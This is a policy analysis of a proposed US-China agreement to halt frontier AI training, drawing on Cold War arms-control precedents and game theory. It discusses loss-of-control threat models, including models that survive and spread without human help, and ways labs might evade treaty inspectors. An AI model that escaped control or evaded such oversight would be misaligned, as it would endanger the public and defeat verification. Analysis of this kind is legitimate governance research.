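Inspection could also expose secrets. For training runs in the monitored range, the draft would require access to weights and training processes, which Chatham House thinks China cannot grant. The draft's confidentiality rules also conflict. Under one article, members will not get access to models they did not train, but another requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, which can include copies of a model, to the United States and China. Negotiators would have to settle which rule prevails.

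The dispute over weights may be less serious than it looks, because the monitored runs would be far smaller than those used to train today's frontier models. Counting chips and slowing connections would protect the most valuable secrets, the weights and code of existing models. Military sites are a harder case, because the draft allows lighter physical access to sensitive facilities and a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it there. The list of declared data centres would also give each side's military a set of targets if the agreement failed.

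### The American lead

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be worse than losing that lead, and that the lead provides little safety if nobody can control what America builds. Only people who think the risk is roughly that high will find this persuasive. An official who puts it at one in ten thousand could reasonably prefer to keep the lead.

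The United States would still have most of the world's chips and could use them to run existing models throughout the economy. Its greater worry would be that China might secretly use the halt to catch up.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this worry. In his main example, the follower is six months behind and gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower no longer gets new ideas from it and needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. But chips accumulate during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can move faster. After a two-year pause, catching up would take less than six months.

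The other side then has less time to detect the cheating and respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worthwhile. These figures assume particular values for each country and computing power that doubles every six months, so they are not forecasts. The argument that monitoring costs will rise is more convincing than the dates, and rising costs are a serious problem for a halt meant to last decades.

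The MIRI draft offers a partial remedy, as it would let the Council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. If the stock of chips stopped growing, Gan's clock would run much more slowly. But a cap would impose a cost on chip makers and their governments that a limit on training alone would not.

Gan also describes Plan A, a rival proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the two countries agree in 2029 but pause only in 2035, once AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. The world would get more benefit from AI before the pause, and safety researchers could use much stronger systems. But inspectors would then have to control the use of dangerous models that already existed, which is harder than preventing their training.

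### What could make restraint impossible later

Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued improvement in algorithms, new ways of building AI that need little computing power, the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive and spread without human help. He rates six more as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. He considers the other four reversible, including governments' refusal to accept foreign inspectors.

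These are one researcher's judgments, not measurements, but the reasoning about dangerous models is strong. Training such a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few. The files of the largest open models fit on an ordinary disk, and developers make many copies during training, so a country that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can greatly speed up the development of a more dangerous one, so a laboratory could build a dangerous model that doesn't look like a weapon.

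This weakens the MIRI draft's assumption, made in 2025, that existing models could not do enough AI research by themselves to matter. The draft therefore lets people keep using those models, which becomes less safe the longer the talks take. If a laboratory has privately trained a model that can do most AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people use it, and the limit of 16 chips might then be far too high.

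Barnett recommends cheap measures that keep the option open: tracking chips, limiting the spread of chip-making machines, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing from large data centres instead of owning it. This advice conflicts with what both coalition leaders are offering. Pax Silica promises its members access to hardware, and China talks of spreading computing power to the Global South. A shared data centre in each region would partly reconcile these aims, since partners would get the computing and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. China's practice of publishing the weights of its best models is harder to reconcile with Barnett's advice.

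He also warns that governments may pass a point of no return without noticing. That is a reason to act early, but it will not easily persuade finance ministers, who would have to pay now for precautions against a threshold that nobody can locate.

### Consent in Washington

Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, which means 67 votes if all 100 attend. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both.

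A president can avoid that vote with an executive agreement. The president can make one alone quickly, but the next president can abandon it just as quickly, and Beijing would know that. An agreement approved by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress is more durable. Richard Nixon took this route in 1972 for an interim agreement with Moscow on missiles. It looks like the more realistic route for AI, though many members of Congress would still have to vote for limits on a leading American industry.

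Congress would have to pass laws in any case, because the draft restricts private companies and individuals. It did so in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms. If the government took over chips or forced their owners to move them, it might have to compensate the owners. A ban on publishing research would raise a First Amendment question that the courts have never settled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled. A ban on large training runs would be much easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing ideas.

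### Carrying out a treaty in China

Formal consent would be easier to get in China. The legislature ratified the WAICO agreement less than four months after the signing, and it would be very unlikely to reject a treaty that Xi supported. It is less certain that officials and companies would obey the treaty.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the London campaign group ControlAI, shows how a treaty can misjudge this. It proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI, enforced in each country by a regulator independent of politicians, with powers to stop training runs, prosecute individuals and even dissolve companies. Critics object that China's one-party system has no place for such a body. In 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market launch of Ant Group, a huge financial technology company, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the financial authorities. The regulators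 were following the mood of the leadership, and could not have intervened so forcefully against its wishes.

Local government is another weak point. Provinces and cities compete for AI companies, and their officials gain from growth and prestige. A city that depends on one large data centre might hide a forbidden training run from both Beijing and Washington. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect their factories. Enforcement improved when Beijing sent its own inspectors.

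Companies might also cheat without help from officials. A laboratory could train several models just under the limit, combine them into a more capable one and show its auditors only the separate models. American companies would be tempted too, but the critics think the temptation is stronger in China, where competition is fierce and internal oversight of companies is weak.

The MIRI draft avoids part of this problem. Each country would name a responsible agency, but that agency would not have to be independent, and the draft relies on foreign inspectors at the declared sites. China already accepts international inspectors at some civilian nuclear plants, where its own regulators are competent even though they answer to the Party. An AI treaty could also combine international inspectors with competent domestic regulators, using central inspection teams that bypass local officials. The Party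 committees inside technology companies could help too, because they give Beijing an enforcement tool that few other governments have.

All of this assumes China's leaders want the treaty to work. If China learns to make advanced chips at home, it will have less to lose from sanctions and less reason to keep its promise. Foreign inspectors and central teams can expose a disobedient city or company, but if Beijing itself decided to cheat, the central teams and Party committees would help hide the cheating.

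## How US-Soviet agreements grew into wider treaties

Under the MIRI draft, two rivals would settle the rules between themselves and then admit other states. The United States and the Soviet Union did this several times while aiming missiles at each other's cities, so their record is the main precedent for a two-party framework. Most experience with verifying arms control comes from nuclear agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in all other arms control since 1945.

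| Agreement | Who settled the terms | Who came in later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nobody; the US proposed it at the UN | Nobody | Failed |
| Hotline, June 1963 | US, Soviet Union | Nobody, though other pairs of states set up their own lines | Both sides used it in the 1967 Middle East war |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | US, Soviet Union, UK | More than 100 states, but not China or France | Moved the members' tests underground |
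| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | US, Soviet Union | Nearly every state | Far fewer nuclear powers than officials had feared |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | US, Soviet Union, after a British proposal | Nearly every state | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | US, Soviet Union | Only Soviet successor states | Eliminated 2,692 missiles; ended in 2019 |

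### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a UN commission with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules.

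Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy the bombs before agreeing on controls. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan failed mainly because only one side had the bomb, even though all the negotiators had seen what it could do. Moscow would have had to stop its programme and open its territory while the Americans kept their bombs through the transition. Without a veto, it would also have faced a UN majority that usually voted with Washington. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version, but the order of concessions would have troubled a less suspicious government too. The MIRI draft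 has a similar problem, because it would freeze China's chip industry while the United States kept most of the world's AI chips.

### The hotline and the test ban

By 1963 both countries had hydrogen bombs, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to nuclear war. During the crisis American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which carried typed text because speech is easier to misunderstand.

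The line proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during their war with Egypt and its allies. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American planes heading for the area were going to the ship's aid. The planned AI incident channel has much the same purpose. A prize-winning student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), proposes a channel on the Cold War model for incidents involving AI in military command systems, and argues that each side needs only one empowered official to run it. The hotline was easy to agree on because it limited nothing and needed no inspectors, but it led to no wider treaty.

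The Limited Test Ban Treaty led to a wider treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, after less than two weeks of final negotiations. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had made both Kennedy and Khrushchev want an agreement, and people in many countries feared radioactive fallout in their food.

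Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides could not agree on how to check a ban. Countries can detect an atmospheric test from abroad, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow offered three, so they banned only the tests that each could detect without entering the other's country. In 1964 most of the non-aligned states at the Geneva disarmament talks backed a compromise that would ban underground tests large enough for seismographs to identify. The superpowers signed a treaty of that type in 1974, banning underground tests above 150 kilotons. Negotiators would follow similar reasoning if they set a training compute threshold by the size of chip cluster that inspectors can find.

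More than 100 states joined the 1963 treaty. Most gave up nothing by joining because they had no bombs to test, and for the same reason their membership did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and nearly all the later tests were underground.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Washington and Moscow shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents, both feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. American and British leaders also worried about Israel, India and China. After China's first test in October 1964, many governments expected India and Japan to follow.

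The American plan for a Multilateral Force would have given West Germany a role in nuclear decisions within NATO, and Moscow would not discuss a non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. By August 1965 Washington had largely dropped the plan. This was a real concession, though most of its European allies had disliked the plan anyway.

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, and they negotiated the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in private. On 24 August 1967 they submitted identical drafts. Both lacked a main part of the treaty, the rules for how inspectors would check compliance, because the two countries had not agreed on them. The drafts also had no article on disarmament. The State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, sent to American embassies the same day, asked other governments to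 support this incomplete text.

Other states then changed the draft considerably. West Germany and its neighbours already had their own nuclear inspectors, under a body called Euratom, and did not want the UN's atomic agency to replace them. Moscow distrusted Euratom because all its members belonged to NATO, and a compromise took months to reach. Johnson joked that "the Germans had practically written the Treaty as it stands now". The non-aligned states, notably Mexico, won an article committing the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The MIRI draft would give ordinary members much less influence than these states had.

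The UN General Assembly endorsed the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968 with 95 votes in favour. The two superpowers, Britain and more than 50 other states signed it on 1 July. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) because they had tested a bomb before 1967, and it banned all other members from having nuclear weapons.

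That evening, Downs (1968), in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, told American viewers that the Soviet general staff would never have accepted such a pact without the rough nuclear equality the Soviet Union now had. His explanation fits the talks on limiting missiles, which Johnson announced the same day, better than the NPT. The NPT did not limit either superpower's arsenal, so Moscow could have signed it even with weaker nuclear forces than the United States.

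The states that mattered most were the hardest to bring in. India refused to join because it faced China and Pakistan, and Pakistan refused because India had. Argentina and Chile likewise refused because Brazil had. Italian officials complained of "second-class status". Many of the reluctant US allies eventually joined, partly because the United States had promised to defend them. China has made no such promise to any WAICO member, so it would have less to offer a partner that thought a treaty left it vulnerable.

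The treaty's effect is hard to measure. The National Security Archive reports that American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to want the bomb, but that only five have built one since. South Africa, one of the five, later gave it up. The political scientist Etel Solingen gives the treaty some credit but thinks leaders' need to survive politically at home may have mattered more. The exit clause is a clearer weakness. Shortly before the signing, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, then withdraw and build weapons quickly. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

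### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention also came from identical drafts, which the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1971. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons in 1968, and President Richard Nixon had renounced American germ weapons in 1969. The convention opened for signature in April 1972. Agreement was easy because American officials thought germ weapons were unreliable and saw little need for them alongside a nuclear arsenal. The treaty had no inspections. A member could complain about a violation to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

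Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union was expanding its weapons programme under a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the real cause but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, described the programme to British intelligence after he defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

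This is the most worrying precedent for a treaty on loss of control. A laboratory growing germs for a vaccine uses much the same equipment as one growing them for a weapon, just as the chips that run chatbots can also train a new model. The danger to the Soviet Union itself did not restrain it either, since it kept the programme going after an accident killed its own citizens.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

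The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had begun deploying a new missile of this kind, the SS-20, in the 1970s, and NATO responded in 1983 by deploying American missiles that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. Each side therefore had missiles to trade away. By 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 and the United States 846.

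Gorbachev accepted inspections on a scale that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and returned to former bases at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a private contractor's plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, parts of which closely resembled the banned SS-20. The Americans therefore X-rayed part of some departing missiles to tell the two apart without dismantling them. AI inspectors would need similar methods to confirm one fact while revealing little else.

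After Moscow agreed to inspections, Washington backed away from its demand to inspect anywhere at any time, because American agencies and companies did not want to be inspected either. American AI laboratories might react similarly if China accepted inspections, though the public debate so far has mostly been about Chinese secrecy.

The INF Treaty never grew into a wider one, although Russia and the United States invited other states to join in 2007. China had no reason to accept. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty had China joined. China Brief's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks* recounts that the United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019, citing Russian violations. American officials had also complained that the treaty barred the United States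 from building missiles that China was free to build.

Most states could join the test ban, the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention without giving up anything they had, but joining the INF Treaty would have required China to give up most of its missiles. This suggests that a US-China limit on frontier training could spread quickly now, while few other countries train frontier models, and would be much harder to extend after a third country had built a large programme.

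### China's path into the treaties

China took no part in negotiating the 1963 test ban. On 31 July, five days before the treaty was signed, Beijing denounced it as a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear monopoly of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The charge was partly right, because American officials hoped the ban would hinder China's bomb programme. President John F. Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out Khrushchev about joint action against the programme. Khrushchev was not interested, although he had quarrelled with Beijing and cut off Soviet help to it.

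China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, little more than a year after the 1963 treaty was signed, and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. It kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980 and has never joined the treaty. The two most powerful countries in the world had gathered more than 100 supporters for the treaty but failed to stop a poor country that was determined to test.

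Beijing took no part in the NPT negotiations, since Taiwan's government held China's UN seat until 1971. It attacked the treaty as discriminatory for years, even though the treaty recognised it as a nuclear power. American officials believed that China, while still outside the treaty, gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, which would have been illegal for an NPT member.

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and the NPT in March 1992. By 1992 it had the nuclear arsenal it wanted and was trying to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. France, the only other recognised nuclear power still outside the NPT, joined the same year. The NPT brought in the state that had most resented superpower rules, but this took 24 years and China was allowed to keep its nuclear weapons.

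### China's position on nuclear limits today

China still refuses to negotiate limits on its arsenal. China Brief reports that Geng Shuang, its UN representative, vowed in October 2020 that China would "never" join three-way talks with the United States and Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, and China turned down American invitations to join a successor, according to The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments... for itself* (2026). On 16 October, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's forces were not remotely on the same scale, so asking it to join disarmament talks now was unfair, unreasonable and impossible.

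SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimated in January 2026 that China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. The day Mao spoke, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that the state with the largest arsenal must make drastic cuts, as Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) reports. He evidently meant the United States, though Russia has more warheads by SIPRI's count. He also asked nuclear states to give up first use of nuclear weapons and keep their promises not to test them.

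China could have accepted New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads for each side without giving up any of its own, so numbers alone do not explain its refusal. But inspections would show an opponent how many weapons China has and where they are, which is more dangerous for a small force than for a large one. China might object to listing its data centres for similar reasons. The United States also has a similar lead in both fields, with about eight times as many warheads as China and seven times as much AI compute. So far, though, Beijing has not publicly demanded that the United States cut back on AI first.

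Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but sets no limits and lists no steps towards any.

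The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. That could be a small opening, but Li and Mao had restated the Chinese position only five weeks earlier. Trump's account also suggests that China still holds to the condition. He told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons if they halted their build-up, and that this was "a hard thing" for him.

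The United States and China last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to meet again because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and the AI dialogue could end the same way. Smaller states may also distrust whatever the three powers produce. Jonathan Eyal of the London think tank RUSI said "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer" about the declaration's criticism of the International Criminal Court, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

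### How far the comparison with AI holds

The strongest similarity to the Cold War is that rivals can share a fear of accidents. Werbach compares frontier AI safety with the Cold War interest in preventing an accidental nuclear launch, since neither the United States nor China wants a system that acts against its makers' intentions. But he expects neither to give up AI that is useful for cyberattacks or spying. A treaty would be easier to reach if it covered loss of control but not military use, as the test ban prohibited tests in the air without banning the weapons themselves.

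International politics can end agreements in both fields. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that two-party deals can avoid gridlock but may break down after events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. No higher authority can punish a great power, so states usually rely on reciprocity, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains. Each complies because the other would otherwise stop. This worked for missiles because a country that responded to cheating by deploying its own felt safer. It works less well for loss of control, because if China secretly trained a dangerous system and the United States resumed training in response, Americans would be in danger from both systems.

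Governments ordered and owned every nuclear weapon, but private companies build frontier AI, and a government may not know what they have built. Arms control has also involved private companies, though, which narrows the difference. Soviet inspectors worked outside a privately owned plant in Utah. China Focus estimates that only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier, few enough for officials to summon each chief executive. It warns that this will change as companies sell more widely abroad and more people can download capable models.

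AI's commercial value is a greater obstacle. Warheads had no commercial use, so the NPT could forbid bombs while promising members help with nuclear power. With AI, the same model may be both dangerous and profitable. A treaty could still copy the NPT's bargain by limiting only the largest training runs, but the companies that would lose the most would be among the richest in the world.

The destruction of software is also harder to verify than the destruction of missiles. Inspectors could watch a crew cut up an SS-20 missile and know that it was gone, but they could not know whether a laboratory had deleted its last copy of a model. The nuclear comparison therefore applies much better to chips and data centres, which inspectors can count, than to finished models. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer comparison for models, because a few vials are enough to restart a stockpile.

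Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew that hydrogen bombs worked, but experts still disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. AI has caused nothing comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima or the Cuban missile crisis, and the break-ins of summer 2026 did too little damage to settle the question. American and Chinese negotiators would have to agree on the likelihood of a disaster before they could agree on how much to give up to prevent it. A joint programme of tests on advanced models might narrow the disagreement if both governments trusted the results.

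## Whether two parties make a treaty easier to reach

The Cold War precedents for a two-party framework are mixed. Washington and Moscow settled most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves and then brought in nearly every other state. But they never widened the INF Treaty, and the Baruch Plan failed although only those two governments really mattered. Supporters of a two-party framework therefore need an argument as well as examples. At its strongest, the argument runs:

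1. The United States and China train nearly all frontier AI, so a limit on both would cover most of the danger.
2. Two governments can agree on terms, and check each other, more easily than many can.
3. Each would be better off if both held back than if both raced.
4. Once they agree, they can bring in other states or keep them from catching up, since they and their partners control the supply of advanced chips.

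If all these claims are true, a treaty between two governments would be much quicker to reach than a global one and protect people almost as well. The distribution of frontier training supports the first claim, at least for now, but the others are harder to defend.

### Vetoes, pairs and punishment

Suppose a treaty needs every party's consent, and each government independently has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a given draft. Two governments will both accept it 64 per cent of the time, and five will all accept it 33 per cent of the time. With 38 governments, the size of WAICO, the chance falls to about one in 5,000. Checking compliance also gets harder. If every party watches every other, n parties make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1 pair for two parties, 10 for five and 703 for 38.

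Both calculations overstate the advantage of small numbers. A state that gives up nothing has little reason to refuse, which is how WAICO collected 37 signatures in about two weeks. Lesotho does not need to watch Mozambique, because neither could train a frontier model. And if the members share an inspectorate, 38 states need 38 sets of inspections, not 703. Small numbers help mainly when every party has something to lose. Even then, the United States and China can each hold out for better terms because neither can go ahead without the other, whereas twenty states can go ahead without a stubborn member.

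The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) asked in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* when states will keep promises that no higher authority can enforce, and why this gets harder as their number grows. A larger group has more trouble working out what its members have in common. Two governments had to understand each other in the Cuban missile crisis, while in the summer of 1914 several had to, and failed. A larger group is also more likely to include a government too weak or short-sighted to keep its side of a bargain. Cheating is harder to punish, too. Responding in kind hurts only the cheater when there are two parties, but with twenty it also hurts eighteen innocent parties and may bring down the whole agreement.

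The United States and China only partly fit this account. Each government contains many people who could block or undermine a deal, from American senators to Chinese provincial officials. Oye notes that arms makers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even in response to a rival's move. AI companies would have at least as much reason to resist a pause.

Punishment in kind is also a poor fit, since resuming training would add to the danger. A penalty in another field avoids this. In Oye's example, a government that fears a sudden devaluation by another state threatens to retaliate over trade, where the two deal with each other constantly. The AI dialogue is already part of the US-China trade talks, so tariffs or rare earths could serve the same purpose. However, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985) observes that linked issues can be incompatible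 as well as compatible. A quarrel over soybeans could also end the AI agreement.

### A race with a shared catastrophe

A simple game shows what two governments would need from each other. Each government either restrains its laboratories or races. The scores below are invented, and each shows how well a government does from its own choice, given the other government's choice.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
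|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

As it stands, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores higher by racing, whether the other holds back (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). Both therefore race and score 2, although each would have scored 4 if both had held back.

Now suppose that racing by one side or both brings a catastrophe with probability p, and that each side loses 20 if the catastrophe happens. Each side then has an expected loss of 20p unless both show restraint.

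| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 − 20p |
| Race | 5 − 20p | 2 − 20p |

If the rival restrains, restraint is now better when 4 is more than 5 − 20p, which is true when p is above 5 per cent. If the rival races, racing is still better by 2 points at every value of p, because the rival's racing already creates the danger. With p at 10 per cent, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, racing together 0, and restraining alone −2.

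Oye calls a game with this order of preferences a Stag Hunt. Hunters who have surrounded a stag will eat well if they all stay in place. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a small meal and lets the stag escape. Nobody gains by deserting reliable companions, but a hunter who doubts the others will take the rabbit. The two governments face the same problem of assurance, since neither wants to cheat a partner that complies, but each will race if it expects the other to.

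In the game, if a government thinks the other will show restraint with probability q, restraint is its better choice when q is greater than 2/(1 + 20p). That threshold is about 67 per cent when p is 10 per cent, 40 per cent when p is 20 per cent, and close to 100 per cent when p is only just above 5 per cent. Two frightened governments could therefore manage with fairly weak verification, while two mildly worried ones would need it to be very strong. For a government that put the risk at 10 per cent, an inspection system that raised its confidence in the other's restraint from 50 to 70 per cent would change its decision.

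Having few parties matters a great deal here, more than it does for vetoes or inspections. Suppose that one racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone, and that each government is 90 per cent sure that each of the others will hold back. With one other party, a government can be 90 per cent confident of restraint, which is above the 67 per cent required at a 10 per cent risk. With four others, the chance that all of them hold back is 66 per cent, just short of the requirement, and with 37 others it is 2 per cent. Only states that could race belong in this calculation, and at present there are very few besides the United States and China.

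### What the game leaves out

The two governments may disagree about p. If Washington puts it at 3 per cent and Beijing at 12 per cent, the United States gets 4.4 from racing alone and 4 from mutual restraint, so it would race even if it could monitor every Chinese chip. President Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax" in September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). For a government that believes this, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections cannot change that, though evidence about the danger might.

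The game also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the risk. If each programme instead has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing disaster, the combined risk from two is 19 per cent. Joining the race then scores −1.8, slightly better than the −2 for standing aside. Once each programme's risk passes about 11 per cent, standing aside is better even if the rival races. A government that believed the risk was that high would stop without a treaty, but neither government has behaved as if it believes this.

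The stakes are also unequal. Oye advises analysts who see states in conflict to suspect that the states have no common interest, a situation he calls Deadlock, before asking what stopped them from cooperating. Trump told the UN General Assembly that America was "leading now over China by a lot" and would keep its lead. If American officials expect to win, they might score a race at 6 rather than 2, before counting the danger, and would then prefer mutual restraint only if p were above 10 per cent. Below that figure, a treaty would fail for a reason unrelated to the number of parties.

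Real negotiators must also decide what counts as restraint. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, points out that a treaty always has many possible versions, so states must bargain over which one they want before they can enforce any. Washington might propose caps in proportion to the computing power each country has now, and Beijing equal caps for both. Each could prefer either version to a race and still hold out for its own. Fearon also argues that the prospect of a long relationship helps states keep an agreement, because each fears losing future cooperation, but makes them bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. A halt meant to last for decades would give both sides a strong reason to hold out, and having only two parties would not weaken that reason.

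The game has one round, but governments can meet again and adjust. Oye, drawing on earlier writers, recommends dividing large deals into stages. A seller who has promised a billion barrels of oil for $30 billion is less tempted to cheat if deliveries and payments are spread out. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree to hold the size of training runs steady for six months, check compliance, and renew. Each side would lose less if the other cheated, and a record of compliance would raise q. The method is less safe near the threshold of very dangerous systems, where one secret training run might do more harm than all the earlier compliance had prevented.

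### Two rivals and relative gains

Each government in the game cares only about its own score, but real rivals also care about who is ahead. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that this concern obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less among three or more. A state with several rivals may still gain on the rest when it concedes something to one of them, whereas between two states every gain for one is a relative loss for the other. This obstacle is therefore greatest in a two-party framework.

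If each government subtracts a quarter of its rival's score from its own, mutual restraint is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 5 − 15p, so restraint is the best reply to restraint only if p is above about 13 per cent. If each subtracts half, the threshold rises to 30 per cent. If each subtracts the whole score, no risk is high enough to make restraint the best reply, because a disaster that hurts both equally does not change the gap between their scores.

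Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less when the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma. This gives supporters of a two-party treaty a partial answer, because a large enough shared danger stops the game from being one. But the danger has to be well above the level at which the game changes. At a 10 per cent risk, subtracting a quarter of the rival's score from each side's own makes it a prisoner's dilemma again.

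Negotiators could try to write terms that keep the current ranking, such as a limit on the largest training runs that still lets American companies benefit commercially from having more chips. But Beijing would then be agreeing to stay in second place. Both governments would be less sensitive about their rank if they had more competitors, but it would be foolish to wait for more countries to learn to build frontier AI just to make bargaining easier.

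### The countries that could catch up

A trade deal between two countries benefits them even if everyone else stays out. A strategic embargo, as Oye notes, can fail if even one supplier stays out, because that supplier can give the target what it needs. A treaty on loss of control resembles the embargo, because if the United States and China agree not to build an uncontrollable system and a third country builds one, they have only delayed the disaster.

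Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but the pause was not enforced elsewhere, developers in another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The estimate is rough. Countries other than the United States and China hold about 18 per cent of AI compute, more than China does, and could start from the open-weight models that Chinese companies have already published. But they would progress more slowly without new ideas from American laboratories.

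Together, the United States and China could get a couple of years, four times as long as the United States could get alone, and they could use that time to recruit other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature ten months after Washington and Moscow submitted identical drafts, though the states that most wanted a bomb took decades to join or never did. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow the two leaders once they understand the danger, and suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions if necessary. Their expectation is plausible for countries without advanced chips of their own.

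But the supply of those chips also depends on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. A two-party framework that relied on cutting off supplies would therefore need the cooperation of at least four other governments. Six parties make 15 pairs, which is still manageable, and the four suppliers would have a real claim to help write the terms.

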